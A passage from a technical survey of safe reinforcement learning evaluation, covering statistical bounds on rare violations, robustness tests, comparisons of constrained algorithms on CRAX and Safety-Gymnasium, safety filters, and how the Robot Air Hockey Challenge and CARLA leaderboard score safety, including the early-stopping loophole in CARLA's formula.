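The final test should run the finished policy on layouts that were not used in training. Safety Gym's random layouts partly meet this requirement, but the training and test layouts are of the same kind. Ray and colleagues also did not set any layouts aside for testing, although their software allows it.

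A harder test would withhold one type of layout from training, such as rooms where the only way through is a narrow gap between hazards. A simpler option is to train on level 1 of a task and test on level 2, which Ray and colleagues suggest for studying how well safe behaviour transfers. Every algorithm should be tested on the same layouts, so that none benefits from an easier set.

### Ruling out rare accidents

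A clean test record doesn't mean that a policy is perfectly safe. Suppose a violation occurs in a share p of episodes. The chance of seeing none in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If the true rate were higher than this, a clean record of that length would occur less than one time in twenty. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who reported operations without complications.

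A robot that completes 128 episodes without a violation, the size of the final test in *CRAX*, could still have violations in about 2.3% of episodes. At 100 episodes a day, that would be about two violations daily. The test would miss an accident that happens once in 1,000 episodes 88% of the time.

To rule out a violation rate of one in 10,000, a tester needs 3/0.0001 = 30,000 episodes without a violation. A test that allows one violation needs about 47,000 episodes. The tester has to fix the number of episodes in advance, because stopping as soon as the record looks good enough invalidates the bound.

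There is little reason to stop at 128 episodes in a simulator. With 1,000 steps per episode, 30,000 episodes come to 30 million steps, which would take about half a minute at the fastest simulation speed CRAX reports and at most three hours at the speeds it measured for Safety-Gymnasium. A real robot that acts 20 times a second would need 17 days.

Looser safety standards take less testing to verify. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show, with 90% confidence, that a policy fails in no more than 5% of episodes. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) finds that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by testing alone takes about three billion failure-free runs. The paper proposes proving mathematically that most cases are safe and testing only the rest. This approach works for some computer programs but would be hard to apply to a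 neural network that controls a robot.

The bound assumes the trials are independent. Episodes with fresh layouts usually are, but steps within an episode aren't, so 128 episodes of 1,000 steps don't count as 128,000 trials.

It also covers only the policy tested. Judging the algorithm requires counting each training run as one trial. If all ten runs produce safe policies, the algorithm could still produce an unsafe one up to 26% of the time, according to the exact formula at 95% confidence. With three runs, the figure is 63%.

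*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that publishing such a bound next to a clean result requires no new data.

### Test under noise and changed dynamics

Even 30,000 episodes without a violation are evidence only about the conditions tested. A real robot has imperfect sensors, worn motors and a load that its designers didn't weigh exactly. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) notes that constrained reinforcement learning often assumes a fixed environment, and that differences between the model and reality can lead to constraint violations.

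Constrained policies may be especially vulnerable to this because the highest return is often right next to the limit. Suppose a robot plans to pass 5 centimetres from a hazard and its sideways error follows a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, it enters the hazard on 0.6% of passes. Doubling the standard deviation to 4 centimetres raises that to 10.6%, about 17 times as many. A low violation rate in the original simulator is therefore weak evidence of a low rate in a slightly noisier one.

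Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, built a benchmark for such tests. It simulates small flying robots called quadrotors and a cart that balances a pole on a hinge. A tester can change five things:

- the starting position and speed
- physical properties such as mass and pole length
- the commands that reach the motors
- the measurements that reach the controller
- outside forces, such as wind.

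The software can repeat the same disturbances for every algorithm. Safety Gym, by comparison, varies only the starting conditions.

Yuan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a pole on a cart, then changed the pole's length or added random noise to the force on the cart. PPO performed better if it had trained with poles of different lengths. RAP, which trains against an opponent that interferes with the controls, performed well with noise in the force but less well with a different pole length. Two controllers that use equations of motion seemed less affected by the pole's length than the reinforcement learning methods, even though one of them started with inaccurate equations.

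RAP's results show why one robustness test isn't enough. A benchmark should test each disturbance separately, at several strengths, and record the cost as well as the return. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, a thesis that uses the same software, treats robustness and transfer as measures of safety alongside constraint satisfaction.

The test should also include disturbances stronger than those in training, or of a different kind. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a simulated runner with disturbances of strength 2.0 and tested it at 1.5. The policy stayed within its limit and earned the highest reward of the methods compared. But the test was apparently milder than the training, so the result doesn't show how the policy performs in conditions harsher than those in training.

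### Sweep the limit and publish both measures

An algorithm that ranks first at a limit of 25 may not at a limit of 10. Testing this requires retraining at each limit, because a constrained algorithm uses the limit while it learns. Scoring old policies against a new limit shows only which of them happen to meet it. *CRAX* varied the limit only for PPO-Lagrangian, so its results can't show whether the ranking of the algorithms would change. Retraining every algorithm at three limits triples the training compute, so a benchmark with limited compute could test multiple limits on just the leading algorithms.

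The published results should give return and cost separately at each limit, each with its own confidence interval, along with the scores of the individual training runs. Each interval has to be calculated with the training run as the unit of analysis. Ten policies tested for 128 episodes each give ten samples of what the algorithm produces, and counting every episode as a separate sample, for a total of 1,280, would make the interval much too narrow.

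Papers should also state which episodes their results come from. The main text of CRAX describes its final scores as averages over 128 evaluation episodes, while an appendix describes the reported reward and cost as sums from training episodes. Because of exploration, training and evaluation episodes can give different costs for the same policy.

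## What comparisons of algorithms have found

The most detailed recent results come from *CRAX*, which tested eight algorithms on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, or 24 environments in all. Each algorithm had ten seeds per environment and a cost limit of 25. PPO is the unconstrained baseline, and PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O adjust a penalty for cost during training. The other four algorithms handle cost in different ways:

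- PPO-Cost subtracts the cost from the reward at a fixed weight
- PPO-Sauté tells the agent how much of its cost allowance is left
- FOCOPS keeps each policy update small while bounding the expected cost
- CRPO works on reward while the cost is within the limit, and on cost when it isn't.

| Algorithm | Highest reward, ignoring cost | Wins (highest reward within the limit) | Share of environments within the limit | Highest average cost in any environment |
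|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 15 | 2 | 12% | 1,244.7 |
| PPO-Cost | 1 | 1 | 50% | 418.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0 | 2 | 96% | 25.3 |
| PPO-PID | 0 | 1 | 79% | 26.5 |
| PPO-Sauté | 3 | 1 | 25% | 480.5 |
| P3O | 1 | 8 | 71% | 29.0 |
| FOCOPS | 3 | 6 | 83% | 32.5 |
| CRPO | 1 | 3 | 58% | 36.3 |

In CRAX, applying the cost limit changes the top algorithm in 20 of the 24 environments. PPO falls from 15 first places to 2, and P3O rises from 1 to 8. CRAX publishes the wins and the shares within the limit, and the table's other two columns are derived from its detailed results.

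### Which algorithm to choose

PPO is the best choice by reward alone, P3O by number of wins, and PPO-Lagrangian by the chance of meeting the limit. PPO-Lagrangian was the only algorithm that met the limit in every level 2 and level 3 environment. FOCOPS is a compromise, ranking second in both wins and share within the limit.

P3O's rate of staying within the cost limit, 71%, understates how safe it is. In the seven environments where P3O exceeded the limit, its average cost was between 25.2 and 29.0, whereas PPO's average cost when it exceeded the limit ranged from 36.7 to more than 1,200.

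PPO-Lagrangian's 96% is partly due to caution. On level 3 of Point Goal, its reward was 7.0, while P3O got 56.0 and also met the limit. Caution also helps FOCOPS, as nine of its 20 passes come from Walker Pathway, Humanoid Velocity and Spider Lift, where it barely learned to move. At level 1 of Walker Pathway, its reward was 877, compared with 9,137 for P3O. An algorithm can even win with almost no reward. P3O's was 0.1 when it won level 3 of Spider Lift, where a six-legged robot has to walk with most of its feet off the ground.

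The wins also split by type of robot, which the totals don't show. All six of FOCOPS's wins are in tasks for the Point robot or the simulated arm, and seven of P3O's eight are in tasks for walking robots. CRAX has four tasks of each type. A benchmark with six of one type and two of the other could easily have a different overall winner, so it makes sense for users to look first at results for robots similar to their own.

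P3O is a worse choice if the training itself has to be safe. CRAX tracked four of the algorithms during training on the level 1 tasks. P3O learned fastest, with an average reward efficiency of 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for PPO-PID. But it exceeded the limit by the most in every task with violations except Point Circle. PPO-PID exceeded the limit by less than PPO-Lagrangian in every task where either exceeded it, as its smoother penalty is meant to ensure.

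The order of the leading algorithms also depends on how strictly the benchmark applies the limit. If it accepted costs up to 25% over the limit, P3O would lose its lead to CRPO, which would have 7 wins, while P3O and FOCOPS would have 6 each. The policies were all trained for a limit of 25, so these counts are weak evidence of how the algorithms would rank if trained for a higher limit.

PPO-Cost uses a fixed penalty. With the same penalty weight, its average cost was 1.0 in level 1 of Humanoid Velocity and 150.8 in level 1 of Point Push. It met the limit in 88% of level 1 environments but only 25% of level 3 environments. These results support Ray and colleagues' argument that a designer can't work out the right penalty in advance.

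### How much return safety costs

The obvious way to measure the price of safety is to compare the best safe algorithm with PPO. But PPO did not have the highest reward in 9 of the 24 environments, so it is a poor guide to what is possible. A better reference is the highest reward that any algorithm earned, safe or not:

price of safety = 1 − (best reward within the limit / best reward of any algorithm).

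On the *CRAX* results, this gives:

| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 8% | 0% | 12% |
| Point Push | less than 1% | 26% | 18% |
| Point Circle | 10% | 31% | 55% |
| Reacher Reach | 14% | 8% | 39% |
| Walker Pathway | 0% | 0% | 61% |
| Humanoid Height | 0% | 59% | 53% |
| Humanoid Velocity | 55% | 70% | 68% |
| Spider Lift | 1% | 20% | 99% |

The median loss of reward from meeting the safety constraint rises from about 5% at level 1 to 23% at level 2 and 54% at level 3. The loss also depends on the kind of constraint. A robot that has to drive around hazards can often find a route that is nearly as good, but a humanoid that earns reward by running has to give up reward to obey a speed limit. In some of the walking tasks, the reward includes a bonus for staying upright, so a robot that stands still still earns part of the reward. The percentages for those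 tasks therefore understate how much forward movement the robot loses.

These figures mix the price of safety with the failings of the algorithms. In level 3 of Humanoid Velocity, the best algorithm within the limit was PPO-PID, with a reward of 902.5 and a cost of 4.2. CRPO had a reward of 2,845.7 and a cost of 36.3. Suppose the robot used CRPO's policy in 64% of episodes, chosen at random, and PPO-PID's in the rest. It would have an average cost of

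0.64 × 36.3 + 0.36 × 4.2 = 24.7,

which is within the limit, and an average reward of 2,146. The price of safety would fall from 68% to 25%. None of the eight algorithms found a policy this good, but their results show that one exists. The measured price is therefore an upper limit on the true one, except where some still better unsafe policy has also gone undiscovered.

The same problem appears on Walker Pathway at level 3, where the algorithms within the limit had average costs of only 6 to 15 and so gave up reward unnecessarily. CRAX tried two remedies: training on the easier levels first, and starting from a policy that PPO had trained without constraints. Both improved results on Walker Pathway but not on Point Goal, and starting from PPO's policy made most of the algorithms break the limit on Reacher Reach.

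### Results from Safety-Gymnasium

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) updated and extended Safety Gym in *Safety-Gymnasium*. They kept the original three robots and added others, along with speed limits, multi-agent tasks and tasks that an agent has to learn from camera images. They also released SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms, and compared them in 54 environments. Later researchers could test new methods against the same implementations.

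Wagner and colleagues did this for their algorithm, SB-TRPO. They compared it with ten algorithms from SafePO on seven tasks, with five seeds, 20 million training steps and a cost limit of zero. Here are seven of the eleven algorithms on two of the tasks:

| Algorithm | Point Goal reward | Point Goal cost | Hopper Velocity reward | Hopper Velocity cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 1,400 | 0.43 |
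| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 970 | 0.09 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 890 | 2.9 |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 860 | less than 0.001 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 160 | 2.1 |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 880 | 0 |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 4.2 | less than 0.001 |

On Point Goal (level 2), the order of these seven algorithms by reward is exactly the reverse of their order by safety. Among all eleven, CUP had the highest reward and the highest cost, and C-TRPO had the lowest of both. The same was true on Car Goal.

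A negative reward in these tasks means roughly that the robot ended up further from its goals. In recordings of Car Goal, Wagner and colleagues saw CPO and C-TRPO avoid the area with the goals and hazards. They attribute this to the recovery mode that both algorithms enter when a policy exceeds the cost limit. In this mode, the algorithm reduces cost and ignores reward. With a limit of zero and a hard task, the policy is over the limit most of the time, so it has little chance to learn the task.

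Safe algorithms lose much less reward on Hopper Velocity, where a one-legged robot has to hop forward below a speed limit. CPO had no violations and still earned 63% of CUP's reward. On Swimmer Velocity, which also has a speed limit, CPO was again very safe, but its reward was −3.8. P3O earned about 110 on the same task, with an average cost of only 0.22.

A cost limit of zero is especially difficult for Lagrangian methods because cost can't go below zero, so their penalty weight can never fall. As Wagner and colleagues point out, the result then depends heavily on the starting weight, and an agent that starts with too large a weight stays overcautious permanently.

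Wagner and colleagues also retrained the SafePO algorithms with a looser limit of 15. On the easier tasks, the algorithms became less safe without gaining much more reward. On the harder tasks, their rewards rose modestly and their safety clearly worsened.

The length of training can matter as much as the limit. On Point Goal, the algorithm from Milosevic and colleagues was still over the limit after 1 million steps but met it after 3 million. Changing its settings didn't solve the problem on Car Button, where it still either exceeded the limit or earned very little reward.

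### Learning from images

Most of these results come from agents that receive exact sensor readings. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) is a benchmark for agents that learn from a first-person view instead. It uses the engine of the video game Doom and has six tasks, each with three levels of difficulty. In one task, the agent has to reach the bottom of a cave quickly, and can either jump and take damage or walk down a slower staircase. In another, it collects weapons for reward, but carrying too many adds to its safety cost and slows it down.

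Tomilin and colleagues designed every task so that the agent can avoid all costs, and made the cost grow with the severity of the harm, for example with the height of a fall. Higher levels add new kinds of danger as well as tighter conditions. The six common algorithms they tested had trouble balancing performance with safety.

*CRAX* gives a more direct comparison because it trained the same four algorithms on the same tasks with both sensor readings and images. On Point Goal, Point Push and Point Circle, every algorithm earned the most reward with sensor readings, less with a camera on the robot, and the least with an external camera. The constrained algorithms also stayed within the limit less reliably with images. On the other five tasks, even PPO learned nothing useful from images. Rankings based on exact sensor readings may therefore be a poor guide for robots that rely on cameras.

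### Can a method avoid violations without losing return?

Two recent methods reportedly reduce violations to zero or nearly zero with little or no loss of performance. However, each method needs more information than the algorithms above, and neither experiment measured everything given up for safety.

A *safety filter* is a program that checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces any that would lead to harm. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, studied what this does to learning. For each state s, let A_safe(s) be the set of actions after which the agent can still stay safe forever. A perfect filter φ follows two rules:

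- if the proposed action a is in A_safe(s), then φ(s, a) = a
- otherwise, φ(s, a) is some other action in A_safe(s).

Oh and colleagues prove that the best policy an agent can learn with a perfect filter earns as much as the best safe policy, provided the agent also runs with that filter. The filter never blocks a safe action, so the best safe policy is still available to the agent. It replaces every unsafe action, so the agent can't do better than that policy.

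The theorem is about the performance lost by using a filter, and it doesn't show that a safe policy gets as much reward as an unsafe one. For example, a humanoid with a speed limit will still be slower than one without a limit, however good its filter is.

Oh and colleagues trained the Car robot on versions of Goal and Circle from Safety-Gymnasium, with five seeds. One of their filters simulates what would happen if the robot took the proposed action and then followed a cautious backup policy. It allows the action only if the simulated robot reaches a safe stop within a fixed time. With this filter, the robot had no violations while learning either task. On Goal, its return matched that of SAC, and that of CPO once CPO had trained for longer. On Circle, its return was higher than both. With a simpler filter, which uses a neural network to classify whether the robot is safe, the robot had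 some violations, but fewer than with SAC or CPO.

These results depend on several conditions:

- The filter has to come first. Oh and colleagues trained the backup policy in a simulator beforehand, so the count of zero violations covers only the training for the task.
- The simulation filter needs a way to predict the effects of actions and a state that is known to be safe. A car can simply stop, but an aircraft can't.
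- The robot has to start somewhere safe, and the environment's rules must not change.

The obstacles in these tasks also stayed in fixed positions, which makes the tasks easier than Safety Gym's random layouts. SAC was not a truly unconstrained baseline, because its episodes ended at the first violation. It could earn no more reward after that, so it learned to avoid violations. Matching SAC's return therefore doesn't show that a method achieved safety without losing return. If a benchmark accepts filters, entrants should also report the steps and violations from training them.

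Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, try to do without a separate filter. Their algorithm, JointSAC, learns to estimate two things together. One is the *safety value*, Q_safe, which is roughly the smallest safety margin that the current policy will reach in the future. The margin g might be the speed limit minus the robot's speed, so it is negative when the robot is going too fast. The other is a joint value, Q, which the agent uses to choose actions. Leaving out the random disturbances that the full version allows for, it is

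Q = (1 − γ) × min(r, g) + γ × min(r + expected future Q, Q_safe),

where r is the reward and γ is a number just below 1, so the second part dominates. The formula caps the value of future reward at the safety value. If the robot is heading for a violation, Q_safe is negative, and no amount of reward can make the action look good. If the robot is safe, the cap should be too high to matter. To ensure this, Rao and colleagues multiply the margin by a large constant, K.

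JointSAC was tested on 11 walking, running and balancing tasks while an adversary tried to push the robot into a safety violation. The cost limit was zero, and each result is an average over 1,500 episodes from five training runs. JointSAC's average cost never exceeded 0.03, and it had the highest reward on six of the tasks.

On the other five tasks, at least one other algorithm earned more reward. The gap was negligible for a balancing pendulum and about 3% in one of the two cheetah tasks with a speed limit. In the remaining three, JointSAC earned between 21% and 28% less than the best competitor. Those competitors all had violations, with average costs of 0.12 to 0.25, so JointSAC's lower reward may result from staying safe or from a weakness in the algorithm. An unconstrained baseline would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Rao and colleagues did not include one.

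JointSAC needs a safety margin that varies smoothly and a full view of the environment's state. A speed limit easily provides such a margin, unlike a rule such as "do not break anything". Agents in HASARD see only what is in front of them, so they would not meet the second requirement. Someone also has to tune K by hand. The proof of safety covers problems with a finite number of states, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that it no longer strictly holds when neural networks are used for estimation.

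Their experiment also included a safety filter, which did much worse than the ones Oh and colleagues tested. It earned less reward than JointSAC on 10 of the 11 tasks, including 1,170 against 3,267 for a hopping robot, and its average cost reached 0.35 on one task. The two papers share an author, so the poor result is unlikely to come from rivals misusing each other's methods. A more likely explanation is that the theorem assumes a perfect filter, and a good filter is harder to learn for a hopping or running robot under attack than for a car that can stop.

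### Which findings hold across benchmarks

The most consistent finding is that the algorithm with the highest return is usually unsafe. This was true in Safety Gym in 2019, in 20 of the 24 CRAX environments, and in both Goal tasks in Wagner and colleagues' comparison. Very low costs are also a warning sign, because the agents that achieve them have often learned to do almost nothing. This happened with Doggo in Safety Gym, FOCOPS with CRAX's walking robots, and C-TRPO in Safety-Gymnasium.

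No algorithm does best on every benchmark. On level 2 of Point Goal in *CRAX*, FOCOPS met the cost limit of 25 and had the highest reward. In the Safety-Gymnasium task of the same name, where the limit was zero, its average cost was 88. PPO-Lagrangian was the most reliable algorithm in CRAX but had an average cost of 42 in Safety-Gymnasium. CPO exceeded the limit almost everywhere in Safety Gym but was among the safest algorithms in Safety-Gymnasium when the limit was zero, mostly because it had stopped pursuing the goal.

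The limit is probably only part of the reason. CRAX trained its algorithms for 25 times as many steps as Wagner and colleagues did, and used different task layouts and algorithm settings. Rankings from simulated robots also may not apply in other fields, where algorithms face different demands. The problems in *SafeOR-Gym*, for example, come from areas such as power systems and scheduling.

The share of return lost to safety constraints varies even more than the rankings do, from none to almost all within CRAX alone. An average over tasks would therefore be of little use for choosing an algorithm for a particular robot. Results for a similar robot, constraint and limit are a better guide, even if they come from a smaller benchmark.

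## Public leaderboards and competitions that score safety

In a public competition, entrants know the scoring rule before they start, so the rule affects what they build as well as where they rank. Three examples are a contest for robot arms that play air hockey, a leaderboard for simulated self-driving cars, and SafeLife, a puzzle world that measures the damage an agent leaves behind. Not all entrants used reinforcement learning. The air hockey winners relied mostly on classical control methods, and one of the top driving programs learned by imitating a hand-written one.

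### The Robot Air Hockey Challenge

Entrants to the 2023 Robot Air Hockey Challenge had to program an industrial robot arm to play air hockey. *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster et al., 2024) describes the rules and results. The organisers ranked entries entirely in simulation, using a simulator with sensor noise, disturbances to the puck and other complications that the entrants' own copy lacked.

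In the qualifying stage, each entry attempted three tasks, with 1,000 episodes of each. In Hit, the arm had to score a goal. In Defend, it had to stop an incoming puck, and in Prepare, it had to move a puck from the edge of the table to a good shooting position. The Air Hockey Challenge's *Evaluation* page sets the penalty points for unsafe behaviour:

- 3 points if the mallet goes beyond the edge of the table, or too far above or below its surface
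- 2 points if a joint goes past its position limit
- 1 point if a joint exceeds its speed limit
- 0.5 to 2 points if the program takes too long to choose an action.

The points roughly reflect the risk to a real arm. A command that sends the mallet out of range could damage the table or the motors, and a joint that passes its position limit triggers the emergency brake. The organisers dropped an earlier penalty for jerky movement, which wears out the motors. Each kind of violation counts only once per episode, which lasts at most ten seconds, so sending the mallet off the table again in the same episode adds no further penalty.

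An entry's total on its worst task decided its tier. A total of up to 500 points made it "deployable", more than 500 and up to 1,500 "improvable", and more than 1,500 "non-deployable". Within a tier, entries were ranked by a weighted average of their success rates. The published scores fit weights of 40% for Hit, 40% for Defend and 20% for Prepare.

Here are seven of the 13 entries, which included two baselines from the organisers:

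| Rank | Entry | Success score | Penalty points on worst task | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AiRLIHockey | 73.8 | 327.5 | Deployable |
| 2 | Air-HocKIT | 66.2 | 341.0 | Deployable |
| 3 | GXU-LIPE | 37.1 | 475.5 | Deployable |
| 4 | SpaceR | 34.4 | 221.0 | Deployable |
| 8 | Kalash Jain | 9.5 | 0 | Deployable |
| 9 | RL3_polimi | 41.0 | 920.0 | Improvable |
| 10 | AeroTron | 35.9 | 594.0 | Improvable |

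### Did RL3_polimi deserve ninth place?

RL3_polimi had the third-best success score but ranked below every deployable entry, including Kalash Jain's, which never scored a goal in Hit and succeeded in only 19.5% of Defend episodes and 8.3% of Prepare episodes.

This order makes sense if the aim is to decide which program to run on a real arm, because a robot that drives its mallet into the table may need repairs, while one that plays badly only wastes time. RL3_polimi's 920 points all came from Hit. If all of them were for a mallet out of range, the mallet went out of range in about 31% of episodes. Liu and colleagues blame the way the team tuned its rule-based controllers, which performed poorly in conditions that were not part of training, and a real table would also be unfamiliar.

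However, the total does not show which violations occurred. If all of RL3_polimi's penalty points were for joint speed, they came from 92% of episodes, but the controller on the real arm won't exceed its speed limits, so the damage might have been slight. Counting only the worst task also made the entry look worse. RL3_polimi had nearly twice as many points as GXU-LIPE on that measure, but only 28% more over all three tasks (1,250.5 compared with 980.5). In Defend, it had the third-best success rate and 1.5 penalty points.

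The ranking is therefore a defensible guide to what to install but a poor one to which method to develop further. A minimum success score would have removed the oddest part of the result. The ranking made little difference in practice, since the competition's rules, published in *Challenge Details*, allowed both deployable and improvable teams into the tournament.

The boundary at 500 is harder to defend. GXU-LIPE finished third and AeroTron tenth, though their success scores differed by only 1.2. GXU-LIPE was 24.5 points below the boundary and would have dropped to ninth if its mallet had gone out of range in nine more of the 1,000 Hit episodes. AeroTron was 94 points above the boundary and would have risen to fourth with 32 fewer violations of the same kind.

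Chance could have decided GXU-LIPE's place. If nearly all of its points were for a mallet out of range, it would have had about 158 bad episodes in 1,000. The standard deviation of its total would then be about 35 points, and a repeat evaluation would put the team over 500 about a quarter of the time. Teams could submit once a day, so one that scored just over 500 could try again.

### Winning by forfeit

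In the Air Hockey Challenge tournament, seven teams played each other in 15-minute matches, each of which the organisers treated as 90 episodes. Under the *Tournament* rules, an agent won if it outscored its opponent and had fewer than 135 penalty points. An agent that went over the limit lost to one that didn't, whatever the score, and the results show a draw when both went over.

A team called AJoy won five matches this way. Its opponents outscored it 195 to 9 in those matches, including one score of 57–2, but each had too many penalty points. These penalties helped AJoy finish fourth, in the middle of the rankings, with 10 goals scored and 357 conceded. Its qualifying results in Hit and Defend exactly match those of the organisers' safe baseline, which suggests that it used that baseline for both tasks.

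The forfeits also gave teams a strong reason to fix their programs. Air-HocKIT, the team that lost despite leading AJoy 57–2, had a fault in the code that chose between skills. It collected between 93.5 and 358 penalty points per match in the first round. Teams then had two weeks to make changes, and in the second round Air-HocKIT never collected more than 17 in a match. It won every match in that round except the one against AiRLIHockey. It still finished one point behind SpaceR, which it had beaten 24–8 and 23–4, because it had gone over the penalty limit in first-round matches.

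GXU-LIPE did not make a similar recovery. It outscored its opponents 92 to 49 overall but exceeded the penalty limit in all 11 matches and won none. It averaged 3.8 penalty points per episode, about eight times its rate in its worst qualifying task. The team had qualified as deployable on three separate tasks but was far from safe when it had to combine them in a full game.

The safety rule did not affect who came first. AiRLIHockey won all 11 of its matches, scoring 270 goals and conceding 8, and never had more than 78 penalty points. It planned its shots with a model of the puck's motion and computed arm movements that respected the joint limits. It used learning mainly to estimate where the puck would go and to choose shots quickly. SpaceR used reinforcement learning for the whole game, but its agent chose only where the mallet should go on the table. Ordinary geometry converted that position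 into joint movements, which made it easier to keep the mallet at the right height.

After the competition, the organisers ran the top three programs on real arms. Delays of about 40 milliseconds could make a movement unsafe even if it had been safe in simulation, so instead of relying on the "deployable" label, the organisers added a safety layer that checked every command first. The programs performed considerably worse than in simulation, but the arms played complete games.

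### CARLA's driving score

CARLA is a driving simulator with a public leaderboard for programs that drive a car through traffic along set routes. Unlike the air hockey tiers, its score merges performance and safety into one number:

driving score = R × P,

where R is the percentage of the route that the car completes and P is an infraction factor. P starts at 1, and in the leaderboard's first two versions, each infraction multiplied it by a fixed number. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* and CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* give the same multipliers for the main infractions: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. A car that completes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42.

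The weakness of this rule is that infractions compound while distance only adds up. Suppose infractions occur at random, at an average rate of k per route, and each one multiplies the score by p. If the car stops after a share x of the route, its expected score, as a fraction of the maximum, is

x · exp(−k(1 − p)x).

The first x is the credit for distance, and the exponential is the average infraction factor. The expected score rises until x = 1/(k(1 − p)), because the credit grows faster than the factor shrinks, and falls after that. This peak comes before the end of the route when k(1 − p) is greater than 1. For collisions with vehicles, where p is 0.60, a car that averages more than 2.5 collisions per route can therefore raise its expected score by stopping early. A car that averages ten does best by stopping a quarter of the way along, which raises its expected score from 1.8 to 9.2 out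 of 100.

### Stopping after 1.5 kilometres

Version 2.0 of the leaderboard had long, difficult routes, and some entrants noticed that stopping early could raise their score. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) used the infraction rate of their own program, TransFuser++, to calculate that its best stopping point was 1.18 kilometres into a route of about 10 kilometres. Since this was only an estimate, they programmed the car to set its target speed to zero after 1.5 kilometres.

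In a test on 20 official validation routes, stopping early made a car's CARLA score about five times as high with no improvement in its driving. When the car tried to drive the whole way, it completed 69% of the route on average, had an infraction factor of 0.04 and scored 0.96. When it stopped early, it completed 11%, had a factor of 0.43 and scored 5.10. (The scores are averages over routes, so they don't equal the product of the other two averages.) CARLA penalises driving too slowly, but it applies that penalty each time a car completes a quarter of the route, and the car never got that far when it stopped early.

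TransFuser++ came first in one track of the 2024 CARLA Challenge and second in the other. None of the leading programs completed more than 18.1% of the distance on the official test routes. Zimmerlin and colleagues conclude that all of these programs used early stopping, whether deliberately or not. This is plausible, but the low figures could also come from cars getting stuck or straying from the route, since either ends the attempt.

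This car stopped because it had covered a set distance, whatever the traffic was doing, and it had driven no more carefully up to that point. That weakens one possible defence of the old score, which is that a car with such a high collision rate ought to stop. A real car would deserve some credit if it pulled over because it recognised that it couldn't drive safely.

The problem came from combining the formula with long routes. Zimmerlin and colleagues also tested their program on Bench2Drive, which has 220 routes of about 150 metres with one hazard each. Bench2Drive uses the same scoring, but a car meets too few hazards per route for stopping early to raise its score. The program scored 84.2 out of 100.

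### Does CARLA's new formula remove the incentive?

In March 2025, CARLA moved to version 2.1 of the leaderboard with a new infraction factor. The organisers explained that participants had worked out the advantage of stopping early and were looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their driving. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the replacement:

P = 1 / (1 + c_1 n_1 + c_2 n_2 + ...),

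where n_j is the number of infractions of type j and c_j is a coefficient for its severity. The coefficients include 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle, 0.60 for a fixed object, 0.40 for a red light and 0.25 for a stop sign. The organisers call the new rule linear, although the sum is in the denominator, so the factor falls steeply at first and then levels off.

To test it in the same way, suppose first that infractions of one type are spread evenly, at k per route. After a share x of the route, the score as a fraction of the maximum is

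x / (1 + ckx).

The slope of this curve is 1/(1 + ckx)², which is always positive, so driving further always raises the score. This also holds on average when infractions happen at random times, as long as no coefficient is greater than 1, and CARLA's largest is exactly 1.0. With a coefficient of 2, a car that averaged more than two or three such infractions per route could again raise its average score by stopping early.

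For a car that averages ten collisions with vehicles per route, the expected scores are:

| Share of route attempted | Old formula | New formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| 25% | 9.2 | 10.9 |
| 50% | 6.8 | 12.8 |
| 100% | 1.8 | 13.6 |

The new formula removes the advantage of choosing a stopping point in advance. But a bad driver has little incentive to finish, because the second half of the route adds less than one point.

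A car that keeps count of its own infractions could still gain by stopping early, though this loophole is much smaller than the old one. Suppose the same car completes the first quarter of the route without a collision, which gives it a score of 25. If it drives on to the end, it can expect about 7.5 collisions and an average score of about 18, so it does better to stop. But it would complete the first quarter without a collision on only about 8% of routes, so the rule "stop at a quarter if clean" would add less than one point to its average. A car also can't count an infraction it doesn't notice, such as running a red light that it failed to see.

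Another drawback of the change is that a program with many collisions gains little by avoiding one of them. Under the old formula, every collision with a vehicle took away 40% of the remaining score. Under the new one, the first takes away 41%, but the tenth takes away only 9%. This shrinking penalty also makes it worthwhile to keep driving.

Zimmerlin and colleagues had instead proposed multiplying the share of the route completed by an infraction factor per kilometre. If a car's infraction rate is steady, that factor does not shrink with distance, so the score rises linearly to the end of the route. The penalty still compounds as the infraction rate increases. This design seems better for separating bad drivers from very bad ones, although the factor would be unreliable for a car that had driven only a short distance.

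### SafeLife's undisturbed world

Both of these competitions list the events that count as unsafe. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) of the non-profit Partnership on AI wanted to test whether an agent could avoid damage that nobody had listed.

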